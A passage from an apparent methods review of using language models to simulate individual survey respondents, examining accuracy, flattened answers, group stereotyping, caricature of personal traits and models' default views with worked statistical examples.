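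| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Relative to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The simulations based on interviews clearly outperform the constant answer, so their ratio of 87 percent is an achievement, while the 89 percent in Twin-2K-500 is less than a constant answer would get. A more informative measure is the share of the distance between the constant answer and the retest that a simulation covers. Simulations based on interviews cover half of it, those based on both interviews and survey answers cover two thirds, and the share is negative for the Twin-2K-500 simulations.

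Even the retest isn't a strict upper limit, because the earlier answers also contain noise. On numerical scales, a model that predicted only the stable part of each person's views would come closer to their next answer than their previous answer does.

Simulations also fell back on generic answers less often when Park and colleagues gave them richer records. With only demographic facts, the simulations matched the answers of a generic simulation, one of nobody in particular, 75 percent of the time and the actual person's answers 61 percent of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent. Peng and colleagues found the reverse when they compared distances.

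Several differences might explain why the simulations beat the constant in this study and not in the other four datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 is a much newer model than GPT-4.1, although Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, also reached 69.0 percent with the same records and no fine-tuning. The records probably matter more. They include each participant's other answers to the same survey, often on related subjects. In a sample of 200 participants, Claude judged that the interview stated or implied 41.4 percent of the answers, even after the researchers had removed survey questions that closely duplicated interview questions.

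The same study also changed only the kind of question, keeping the people, the model and the records the same. Participants played five economic games for real money, deciding for instance how much of a sum to give to a stranger. No interview stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and survey answers missed the real choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice in each game missed by 0.28, so the simulations no longer had an advantage over that method.

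Within each game, these simulations' choices correlated with the participants' at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.44 for the retest. Correlating across each person's five choices instead gives 0.45, but that mostly reflects knowledge of which games lead people to part with more money. The fine-tuned Qwen model achieved the lowest error, 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

### Whether a good forecaster should stay near the mean

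This last result suggests that flattening, or a narrow spread of answers, could be a sign of sensible caution. Someone who knows little about a stranger is right to predict an answer close to the average, because guesses far from the average will usually be less accurate.

The defence can be made precise. Take the best guess to be the one with the smallest expected squared error, which is the average answer among all people who share the same record. The errors of such guesses are unrelated to the guesses themselves, since otherwise one could use the relation to improve them. It follows that the covariance between guesses and answers (the average product of their deviations) equals the variance of the guesses. With s for standard deviation, the correlation is therefore

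r = s(guesses)² / (s(guesses) × s(answers)) = s(guesses) / s(answers).

A narrow spread alone is not a fault, because best guesses that correlate with the real answers at r should spread exactly r times as widely as those answers. A forecaster whose guesses correlate at 0.5 should produce half the real spread. Even a forecaster who knew all the stable signal in Twin-2K-500 and none of the noise would produce only 0.78 of the real spread, the square root of 0.612.

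A simulation could also produce a realistic population instead of the best guess for each person, by drawing each person's answer at random from those that people with the same record give. These answers would vary as much as the real ones, but they would correlate less with them, because the draw adds randomness unrelated to the particular person. If the best guesses correlate with the real answers at r, the draws correlate at only r².

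The mega-study fits neither pattern. Its correlation is about 0.2, so best guesses should show 0.2 times the real spread and random draws should show all of it. The simulated answers showed about 0.63 times the real spread. This comparison is rough because the correlation is an average over 164 outcomes, while the spread is a median over 133 items with a slightly different setting of the model. Some individual items may also fit one of the patterns even though the summary figures don't.

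However, restricting the comparison to the 133 items makes little difference. The more generous de-meaned R² is 5.70 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. The same calculation from the table of four datasets gives a correlation of 0.23 and a spread of 0.58 for Twin-2K-500, and a correlation of 0.14 and a spread of 0.49 for SocSci210. Only GPT-3's answers to the election survey look like random draws, with a correlation of 0.33 and a spread of 0.99, and that result comes from just four items. In the economic games, the simulations with the richest records had a correlation of 0.11 and a spread of 0.55.

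So the simulated people vary less than a real population, but the differences between them are still too large for predictions that contain so little information. The best estimate of the real difference between two people is the simulated difference multiplied by the correlation and divided by the relative spread. With the mega-study's figures, the multiplier is 0.2 divided by 0.63, or about 0.32. If two simulated people are 10 points apart, their real counterparts are on average only about 3 points apart in the same direction.

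This also explains why the item mean scores higher than the simulations. Suppose a model gets the average right, its answers correlate with the real ones at r, and its relative spread is k. Its average squared error, as a multiple of the error from predicting the mean for everyone, is

1 + k² − 2rk.

The model does better than the mean only if k is less than 2r. In the mega-study, k is 0.63 and 2r is about 0.4, so the model would do worse than the mean even if it got the averages right. It would also do worse in the economic games, where k is 0.55 and 2r is 0.22. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues report a relative spread of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers. The correlation is somewhat high because it is estimated for the opinions underlying the answer categories, but k is still well below 2r, which is 1.28, and the simulations do better than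 the mean there.

The evidence suggests that the excess variation is not random. The spread of 0.63 comes from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, where the model picks the most likely next word at each step, which adds almost no randomness. When Park and colleagues ran their simulations of 200 participants twice, 87 percent of the choices in the economic games were the same both times, compared with 53 percent when the participants themselves played again. So the simulated people differ from one another consistently, but mostly not in the ways the real people do. Some of these differences follow the demographic facts in the record, since the mega-study's full simulations were closer to simulations given only those facts than to the participants.

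## Answering as a member of a group

Almost every record includes demographic facts, and a model can rely on these when nothing else in the record is relevant to a question. If the record of the woman who distrusts government doesn't mention cameras, the model can still use her age, region and party to guess what people like her tend to think. Stereotyping occurs when group membership predicts the simulated answers more strongly than it predicts the real ones.

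A single answer cannot reveal this, since the woman may simply agree with her group. The test requires many people from different groups. It compares how much of the variance in real and simulated answers lies between the groups, a share that statisticians call eta-squared:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

η² is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate η² for real people and for their simulations, then subtract the real value from the simulated one. A positive difference indicates stereotyping.

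### Wider gaps between groups, less variety within them

Simulations can exaggerate the differences between groups and still make people too similar. In its summary of earlier research, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, says that AI estimates tend both to stereotype groups and to understate disagreement. An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100.

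| | Real people | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first group | 45 | 35 |
| Average of the second group | 55 | 65 |
| Spread within each group | 25 | 5 |
| Total spread | 25.5 | 15.8 |
| Share of variance between groups (η²) | 4% | 90% |

The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the squared distance of the group averages from the overall average of 50. For the real people this is 25² + 5² = 650, which gives a standard deviation of 25.5. For the simulations it is 5² + 15² = 250, which gives a standard deviation of 15.8. The gap between the groups is three times as large in the simulations, at 30 points instead of 10, but the total spread is more than a third smaller.

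The simulations include almost no one who disagrees with their own group. If answers follow bell curves, a random real member of the first group gives a higher answer than a random real member of the second 39 percent of the time, but among simulated members this happens in only about one in 90,000 pairs.

Suppose also that the small remaining differences within each simulated group are unrelated to the real ones. The simulated and real answers then correlate at 0.19, and the simulated spread is 0.62 times the real one. The mega-study's figures were about 0.2 and 0.63. A model that used only people's group, and exaggerated the difference between groups, could therefore produce results much like the mega-study's. Other kinds of error could too, and simulations based on the full records did have a higher correlation with the real answers than those based on demographic facts alone.

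A high η² can come from too little variety within groups, even when the gap between them is accurate. Suppose the real averages of two groups are 45 and 55. A model that answered 45 for everyone in the first group and 55 for everyone in the second would get both averages exactly right and have an η² of 100 percent. Its simulated people would still be stereotypes, because none of them would differ from the rest of their group. Researchers therefore need to report the gap as well as η².

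### Tests with demographic profiles

Chen and colleagues used ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. For each question, they gave two Claude models and two Llama models short demographic profiles of about 100 respondents, without any of the respondents' other answers.

The most extreme result was for Americans' confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variance in real answers and up to about 67 percent in simulated ones. Among real people, the share with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories. Political views also explained about 10 percent of the real variance and 60 to 69 percent of the simulated variance in answers about whether it is better for men to earn the money and women to look after the home.

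The typical excess was much smaller. When the models gave a single answer for each person, the median difference in η² was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. The American figures also come from only three questions, because η² requires ordered answers. For the other questions, Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures association between unordered categories. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Cramér's V was significantly too high for 22 of 40 American combinations of question and grouping.

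Part of the exaggerated difference between groups probably comes from the task itself. A model given only a demographic profile has little else to distinguish one person from another. Asking for a single answer also widens gaps. Suppose 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of another support a policy. A model that gives the most likely answer for each person will have everyone in the first group oppose the policy and everyone in the second support it, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

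A model that did only this would still get the order of the groups right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 often didn't. It misidentified the group that most often gave high answers in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones, although with samples this small some of these errors are due to chance. It also produced a gap of 74 points between education levels on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, when the real gap was under 5 points.

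Party seems to have an especially strong influence. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict the policy opinions of respondents to a large American election study. On every issue, the predictions depended heavily on the respondent's party, and there was much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately.

Other studies find that models understate some differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. The models also rarely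 matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

Flattening can occur without stereotyping. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), simulated answers about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale, but age, gender and education had as little effect on them as on the real answers. Simulations often exaggerate group differences, especially where politics is involved, but researchers cannot assume this will happen with a new question or grouping.

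### Stereotyping in the mega-study

Peng and colleagues conclude that the simulations in the mega-study rely heavily on demographics and make too little use of the rest of a person's record, even though it contains much more than their group. To look for stereotyping, they compared the answers based on full records with those based on demographic facts alone. The two differed by an average of 0.132. The full-record answers differed more from the empty persona's answers (0.175) and from the real people's (0.252).

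These distances are weak evidence of stereotyping, because a faultless forecaster would produce the same order. Imagine one that always makes the best guess from the information it receives. Adding the demographic facts moves its guess away from the guess it would make about anybody, and adding the rest of the record moves it again. For such guesses, the average squared distances add up:

(full record to empty persona) = (full record to demographics) + (demographics to empty persona).

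The full-record answers must therefore be at least as close to the demographic answers as to the empty persona's. Peng and colleagues measured absolute rather than squared distances, but the same reasoning roughly applies.

The large distance from the real people is equally weak evidence, because even good guesses lie far from answers that are hard to predict. The small gain in accuracy from using the full records instead of only demographic facts doesn't prove much either. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical method based on decision trees, on real participants' answers to each question, and the full records improved its accuracy only marginally too. The simulations' small gain may therefore reflect a failure to use the records, but it may also reflect how little the records reveal about these questions or how insensitive the accuracy measure is.

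The mega-study's results are thus consistent with stereotyping but do not show how much of it occurred. Comparing η² in the real and simulated answers would test this more directly, and anyone can make the comparison because Peng and colleagues have published their data.

### Pew's synthetic respondents

In September 2026, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which tested whether simulated respondents can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. The models answered as digital twins of human respondents, using profiles built from a list of variables about each person. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the simulated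 respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers appear nearly universal.

This is the same combination as in the invented example, and it leads to errors about individuals. If the simulated average for a group is 10 points too high, the simulations of its members must be wrong by at least 10 points on average. Near-unanimity also guarantees errors. If 95 percent of simulated respondents choose an answer that only 70 percent of real people choose, then at least 25 percent of the people have a simulation that gives this answer when they would not.

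A simulated poll could match every group's average and still be wrong about nearly every member, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Findings about groups also can't show whether a particular person's simulation has followed her group, since it may be wrong for other reasons. A model given a two-hour interview has evidence that a profile of variables may lack, so the size of Pew's errors doesn't show how large the errors would be for people with such records.

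### Whose simulations are more accurate

Peng and colleagues also examined whether the simulations were more accurate for some participants than others. They calculated each participant's average accuracy across all outcomes and trained an XGBoost model to predict it from the 14 demographic facts. They then varied each fact while holding the others constant. Predicted accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance.

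They suggest that the text used to train language models represents some of these people better than others. The result for moderates may have a simpler explanation. The simulated answers vary too little, so they often miss people with extreme views by a wide margin. Accuracy will be higher for someone who usually answers near the middle, even if the model has learned nothing about them. Education and income could have a similar effect if people with more of either tend to answer closer to the average. Comparing the model's accuracy for each group with the accuracy of predicting the mean answer to each item would help separate these explanations.

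Similar differences appear when models receive only demographic profiles. Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Shor and colleagues found that predictions became much worse for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. Stereotyping would have this effect, because a model that relies mainly on party will answer for a Black Republican as it would for any other Republican. Models may be worst at simulating the people whom ordinary surveys struggle to recruit, even though companies often promote simulated respondents as a way to reach them.

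### When group membership is fair evidence

A model can be right to use group membership. If the woman's record contains nothing else relevant to cameras, her party and region are evidence about her answer. In the two-group example, the best guess for a member of the first group is 45 if nothing else is known. Guessing each group's real average gives an average squared error of 625, compared with 650 for guessing 50 for everyone.

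This is an improvement of only 4 percent, because people within a group differ so much. Knowing which group a real person belongs to often provides similarly little information. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which facts about people usually explained less than 10 percent of the variance in how they labelled texts. It also cites a study in which people with the same demographics had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

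Fröhling and colleagues also expect such facts to be more useful for questions where people's answers vary widely, because a model needs to know how people differ in order to predict who will say what. When nearly everyone agrees, the model's usual answer is often already the majority's, and extra facts may only push the model away from the right answer.

Exaggeration quickly cancels the small benefit of knowing someone's group. If the model guesses 35 and 65 instead of 45 and 55, its average squared error rises to 625 + 10² = 725, which is worse than ignoring the groups. More generally, let W be the variance within groups and B the variance between them, and suppose the model multiplies each group's distance from the overall average by f. Its average squared error is then

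W + B(f − 1)²,

compared with W + B for a model that ignores the groups. Group membership therefore improves the guesses only if f is between 0 and 2. A model that more than doubles the real differences, or reverses them, would do better to treat everyone alike.

Models may often cross this line. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap between the most and least inclined groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. They measured gaps in the share of people giving high answers, so these ratios are only loosely comparable with f. Ratto's results are more direct evidence, because the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group would have been.

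When a model has a detailed record of a person, even a realistic group difference can mislead it. Suppose members of the woman's party are less willing to accept cameras only because more of them distrust the government, and her record already states that she distrusts it. A model that lowers its estimate of her willingness because of her distrust, and again because of her party, counts the same evidence twice. If her record also shows that she disagrees with her party about policing, that disagreement is probably a better guide to her views on cameras than the party's average.

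Researchers can test for this by changing only the party in a person's record and measuring how far the simulated answer moves. They should compare that shift with the difference between real people who have similar records but belong to different parties. If the real answers differ by 2 points and the simulated answer moves by 15, the model is giving party too much weight. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes swaps of this kind for simulated survey respondents. Changing any of the demographic fields given to the models changed their answers, even where human data did not support an effect.

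## Exaggerating a person's known traits

A model can also exaggerate a person's real, distinctive traits. The simulated answer of 5 to the camera question, for example, greatly overstated the woman's real distrust of government. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) adapts Perkins's (1975) account of caricature into a testable definition of this error, which has two conditions.

The first condition is individuation, meaning the output must differ from what the model produces for nobody in particular, in ways that make the subject recognizable. The second is exaggeration, meaning the distinguishing features are stronger than a sensible response to the question calls for. A cartoonist who enlarges a politician's already large chin meets both conditions, but one who draws an unrecognizable face has only distorted the subject. If the model gives its default answer of 70 for the woman, the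 answer is wrong but cannot be a caricature, because nothing in it comes from her.

### Measuring caricature in text

Cheng and colleagues built their method for free text. They had GPT-4 write comments for an online forum as members of various groups, such as conservatives or nonbinary people. The comments covered 30 subjects, each in a general version ("abortion") and a specific one ("should abortion be legal?"). GPT-4 wrote 100 comments for every combination of persona and topic.

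The method needs two control runs. The default-persona run replaces the persona with the word "person" but keeps the topic, to show what the model writes about that topic for no particular speaker. The default-topic run shows what the model writes for the persona when no topic is given.

To test individuation, Cheng and colleagues converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of the comments to tell the simulation's comments from those of the default-persona run, then measured its accuracy on the rest. If the classifier does no better than chance (50 percent), the simulation is not a caricature and the test ends there.

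To measure exaggeration, they first found the words that were significantly more common in one control run than in the other. This produced a set of persona words and a set of topic words, which they also represented as lists of numbers. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis that points from the topic towards the persona. The cosine between a comment and this axis, which lies between −1 and 1, is higher the more the comment leans towards the persona. The final score places the simulation's average cosine, c, between those of the two control runs:

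score = (c(simulation) − c(default persona)) / (c(default topic) − c(default persona)).

Suppose the cosines are −0.10 for the default persona, 0.30 for the default topic and 0.10 for the simulation. The score is then (0.10 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.5, so the simulation is halfway between the two defaults. A score of 0 means the comments lean no further towards the persona than anybody's comments on the topic would, and a score of 1 means they lean towards it as much as if the model had received no topic.

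The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default, though it was least accurate for men and women. In the forum comments, the exaggeration scores were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. When asked about computers and electronics, for example, the simulated nonbinary commenters wrote mainly about identity issues.

General and uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships scored highest for exaggeration. When Cheng and colleagues made the health topic more specific in five steps, the score fell. A broad topic gives the model little to respond to, so it may fill its answer with the persona's traits. The camera question should carry less risk of this because the two-day limit gives a respondent something definite to consider.

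The score doesn't use any text by real people, so it cannot show whether real conservatives bring up politics just as often. A low score also doesn't guarantee quality. The simulated women scored low, even though some of their comments were about enjoying a new vacuum cleaner.

### Applying the measure to one person

Cheng and colleagues' framework allows the persona to be a specific individual, but they tested only groups. *Shachi* (2025) repeats the experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo and the same number of personas and topics. No published study appears to have used the framework on a named person.

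Doing so would be fairly simple. The model would write about street cameras twice, first with the woman's record and then with an empty persona. In a third run, it would get her record and a request to write a comment on nothing in particular. Her own writing about cameras, if she has done any, would supply the human benchmark that the original study lacked. Suppose her comments have an average cosine of 0.02 on the axis from the worked example. Her own score is then 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3, so the simulation's 0.5 is an exaggeration. If her comments also scored 0.5, the simulation would be faithful in this respect, however much it dwelt on her distrust.

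The method would still miss some errors, because it measures what a text is about more than which side it takes. The woman might write that she doesn't trust the council at all but can accept two days of footage. That comment would score high, but so would one that cited the same distrust as a reason to reject the cameras outright.

### Traits and attitudes that fit together too well

Numerical answers contain no wording to analyse, so researchers look at how strongly simulated answers depend on one another and on the record. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used data from 816 Chinese participants. They gave models each person's 20 answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five, a set of broad personality dimensions, and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as that person, on subjects such as anxiety, resilience and coping with uncertainty.

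In their written reasoning, these models first condensed the 20 answers into a short portrait, for instance of someone sensitive, prone to worry and rather pessimistic, and then answered from the portrait. The importance they gave to the five dimensions closely matched that in a statistical model trained on the real data (a correlation of 0.98), but for the 20 individual answers the correlation was only 0.21. The models could therefore portray someone who worries often but is seldom upset as generally anxious. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, but when Liu and colleagues gave the models only the portraits, the simulated answers kept much the same structure.

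They then compared the correlations between traits in the real and simulated data. Gemini 2.5 closely reproduced the pattern but made the correlations stronger, with a slope of 1.42, so a real correlation of 0.30 became roughly 0.43 in the simulated data. The slope was above 1 for every language model they tested.

Liu and colleagues think the models filter out noise. People answer carelessly or misread questions, which weakens the correlations between their answers, and models don't do this. They report that correlations were stronger among the 309 participants who had not rushed, and that adding random noise to a model's answers reduced its slope from 1.55 to 1.12. The models with the steepest slopes also predicted people best. But excluding the hurried participants strengthened the real correlations by only about 8 percent, far less than the 42 percent to be explained.

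Much of the rest may come from the method, as with the overly strong correlations that Ma and Powell found. Real anxiety also depends on health, work and luck, while a simulation that receives only 20 personality answers can depend on nothing else. It is possible to work out how large this effect would be even in perfect forecasts. Let r be the real correlation between a trait and an answer, and R the correlation between the best linear guesses and the real answers. The guesses have the same covariance with the trait as the real answers do, but only R times the spread, so their correlation with the trait is

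r / R.

If R is 0.7, every such correlation grows by a factor of 1.43, almost exactly as much as Gemini's did. Correlations that are too strong therefore make the simulated people a poor substitute for a population, but they don't prove that the answers for any one person are too extreme.

Models also exaggerate the structure of political attitudes. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude items. Attitudes on different issues were substantially more correlated in the simulations than in the survey, a property political scientists call constraint. The models overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones, so people who are, for example, conservative about taxes and liberal about religion would be rarer in the simulations. Controlling for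 the demographic traits in the personas reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, which suggests that exaggerated group differences cause much of the excess.

Professional facts can have a similar effect. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as 277 real philosophers, based on details such as their specialisms and where they took their doctorates. The simulated views correlated too strongly across questions. The models also gave specialists in a field its stereotypical views, even where neither the 277 philosophers nor a larger survey of 1,785 showed such a link. The size of the excess correlation is uncertain because the real philosophers had answered only 19 percent of the questions, while the models answered 36 to 70 percent.

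Such coherence can produce false findings. *Plausible but Not Valid* uses an employee survey to test whether one attitude affects another through a third. On four of seven such paths, the effect was significant among the simulated employees but not among the real ones.

### Too much weight on a few facts

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured exaggeration in a way that avoids the problem with correlations. They simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey from 28 countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 ratings of personal values, such as how much they care about nature or tradition. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions about trust, immigration, climate change and other subjects, one at a time.

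Suchecki and Florès used the same regression for people and models to split the variance in their answers into a part the profile predicts and a remainder. The table shows both parts as multiples of the total variance in people's answers.

| | Predicted by the profile | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

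Flattening and exaggeration occur together, as in the example of the two groups. The simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, but their profiles account for two to three times as much variance.

Good forecasting cannot account for this. The best guesses from each profile would give about 0.19 in the first column and zero in the second. Measured by the square roots of the first-column values, the differences that Gemini derived from the profiles were about 1.8 times as wide as they should have been, and GPT-5-mini's were about 1.6 times as wide. The differences were also partly wrong, since the simulated answers correlated with the matched person's at 0.28 and 0.26, while guesses from the regression would reach about 0.44. When two simulated people were 10 points apart, their real counterparts were on average only about 3 points apart, which is similar to the result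 in the mega-study.

Both models relied especially on the personal values, which accounted for more than half of the predictable variance in Gemini's answers and about 70 percent in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The value closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential fact from the profiles given to GPT-5-mini, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The model seems to answer from whatever in the profile is most obviously relevant, which resembles the topic matching in HugAgent. In the woman's record, the most obviously relevant fact would be her distrust of government.

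The layout of the prompt may have contributed, because the values always came immediately before the question and Suchecki and Florès did not test other orders. Their profiles also contained no attitudes or interviews, and a model given a richer record might weigh its details more evenly.

### Real people made more extreme

Giving a model more of someone's own words can make the exaggeration worse. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 American election. Six models replied to the same posts the real users had replied to. For each user, the models received either a number for the user's political leaning or the user's name, biography and 30 past tweets.

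With the tweets, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users supported the Republican side about 95 percent of the time, up from 45 percent with the number alone. But its replies for neutral users also became partisan, and the share that were neutral fell from 71 to 13 percent. Some of these partisan replies may be realistic, because users also count as neutral if they praise both sides equally often.

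The style of the replies is clearer evidence. Only about 4 percent of the real tweets contained a hashtag. Hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 were up to 10 to 15 times as frequent in DeepSeek's tweets as in real ones, and the rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as frequent. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in the prompt. Faithful imitations would land in the upper half about half the time. Most models' replies landed there more often, and many replies from Google's models were at least as toxic as the most toxic tweet in the prompt. The larger Gemini model was a partial exception, since it came closest to the users' real political output.

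Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the models' training rather than to the prompts. In the prompt with the tweets, however, they told the model that the biography reflected the user's "ideology" and "values", and all the tweets came from a collection about the election. Both may have encouraged partisan replies.

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested imitations of famous people, including Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Three older models received only the person's name, a policy topic and an instruction to write a tweet exclusively in that person's style. Text-analysis software scored the tweets from 0 to 100 for how authoritative and how positive they sounded. The table gives the medians.

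| | Authority, Trump | Authority, Obama | Positivity, Trump | Positivity, Obama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own tweets | 62.84 | 79.51 | 20.23 | 20.23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.23 | 94.84 | 75.77 | 96.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.57 | 92.24 | 3.20 | 88.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.89 | 63.73 | 33.54 | 78.39 |

GPT-4o raised the authority scores of both Trump and Obama, and the gap between them shrank from 16.7 to 10.6 points. Alsadhan describes GPT-4o as exaggerating Trump's authority, but a change that makes the two men sound more alike is not a caricature of either. It probably reflects GPT-4o's own manner. Gemini nearly doubled the original gap, to 31.7 points, which does fit the definition of a caricature.

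All three models made Obama sound much more cheerful than Trump, in line with their public images, although the median positivity scores of the two men's real tweets are identical. That score may just be what the software gives short texts without emotional words. If so, the models gave the two men contrasting emotions that their real tweets usually lacked.

Accuracy scores are less useful for detecting exaggeration. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models vote as individual members and achieve an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. That score does not measure whether the simulated members followed their parties more strictly than the real ones.

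### Extreme answers that are correct

The woman's real answer to the camera question is 60, and the population's average is 50. If people with records like hers average 35, the best guess for her is also 35, which is 15 points below the population average. A simulation that answers 5 puts her 45 points below that average, tripling the effect of her distrust. This exaggeration accounts for 30 points of the simulation's 55-point error. The other 25 points are the difference between her real answer and the average for people with similar records, which nobody could have predicted from her record.

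Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, suggest a reason for such errors. They argue that simulations built on fixed personas assume a trait works the same way in every situation, which decades of personality research contradict. The woman's distrust may matter a great deal if the state keeps footage for years but very little if it deletes it after two days. Harry and Feng also prove, under two assumptions, that no amount of detail in a fixed persona can make up for this. The proof may not cover a long interview, in which she might explain what would change her mind.

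Suppose a neighbour has nearly the same record but really would answer 5. The same simulated answer is right for him, so an extreme answer is not in itself a sign of caricature. Checking how well a model does on people with extreme views is not enough either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* examines people with especially low or high trait scores and reports that most models stayed close to a general expectation, with GPT-4 a limited exception. Even a very good forecaster would do this to some extent. The best guess from the records of both the woman and her neighbour is 35, but that is 30 points too high for the neighbour and looks far too cautious.

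Grouping people by their simulated answers is a fairer test. If a model answers 5 for each of a hundred people and their real answers average 35, it is exaggerating, even though a few of them would have answered 5.

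## Answering with the model's own default views

When a record contains nothing useful, a model may revert to its default voice, answering as it would with no person to simulate. Researchers can distinguish this error from falling back to the average human answer only on questions where the model's default differs from that average. In the camera example, real people average 50 and the model's default is 70, so simulations that drift towards 70 are moving away from the human average.

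The strength of this pull can be measured by comparing three averages for an item. Let m be the average of the real answers, s the average of the simulated individuals' answers, and e the average answer of the empty persona. Then

pull = (s − m) / (e − m).

A pull of 0 means that the simulations are right on average, and a pull of 1 means that their average is the same as it would be without any records. If a hundred simulated residents average 66 on the camera question, the pull is (66 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.8. The ratio is unreliable when e and m are nearly equal, so with many items it is better to plot s − m against e − m and take the slope. The two differences should use values of m from separate groups of respondents, because an error in a shared m shifts both by the same amount and can look like a pull.

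Even a strong pull doesn't show that the model is expressing a view of its own, because the empty persona's 70 could be a poor estimate of what people think. One check is to ask the model what the average resident would answer. If it estimates 50 but still answers 70 with an empty persona, the 70 is not a mistaken estimate of public opinion.

### Trust, technology and party donors

In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues found that the simulated people often differed from the real ones in a consistent direction. The simulated people were more trusting, cared more about social causes and worried less about technology. The table gives average ratings, except in the last row, which shows how much the rated fairness of a firm's hiring changed when an algorithm rather than a person screened the applicants.

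| | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 2.22 |
| Willing to pay higher taxes for everyone's health care (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.61 |
| Important that an employer invests in sustainability (1 to 5) | 2.88 | 3.45 |
| Ads matched to the web page violate my privacy (1 is "not at all") | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Effect of an algorithm on the fairness of hiring (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.30 | −0.04 |

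The gap in trust is large, about two thirds of the standard deviation among real people. But a gap between simulations and people can have several causes. To attribute it to the default voice, we also need to know how the empty persona answers the same question. Until someone makes that comparison, the details of individual studies offer some clues.

In the privacy study, each participant rated one of six advertising practices. For three of these practices (no ads, untargeted ads, and ads matched to the page), all 604 simulations answered 1, so the records made no difference. Stereotypes and caricatures would have varied from person to person. The average human ratings for these practices were higher, ranging from 1.74 to 2.66. But 1 may have been the most common human answer, in which case a model that always chooses the most likely option would give it without holding any view about privacy.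 Something similar probably happened with the question about the participant's father's education. Nearly all the simulations answered that he had only finished high school, while the real fathers' education varied widely.

A study of how people judge political donors provides a clearer case. Participants rated their impression of invented people on a nine-point scale. Real participants rated a donor to their own party 0.60 points higher than someone who gave to neither party, while the simulations rated the same donor 0.34 points lower than someone who gave to neither. Real participants were indifferent to someone who gave to both parties to find common ground (−0.07), while the simulations liked this person (+0.66).

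Stereotyping or caricature should make a simulated partisan friendlier to donors on their own side, and falling back to the human average would have produced a gain of 0.60. A preference for avoiding party politics, or for reaching across party lines, is more typical of a public chatbot than any of these. Peng and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to discount signs of conflict between groups. But the simulations weren't neutral, since they rated donors to the opposing party at least as harshly as people did.

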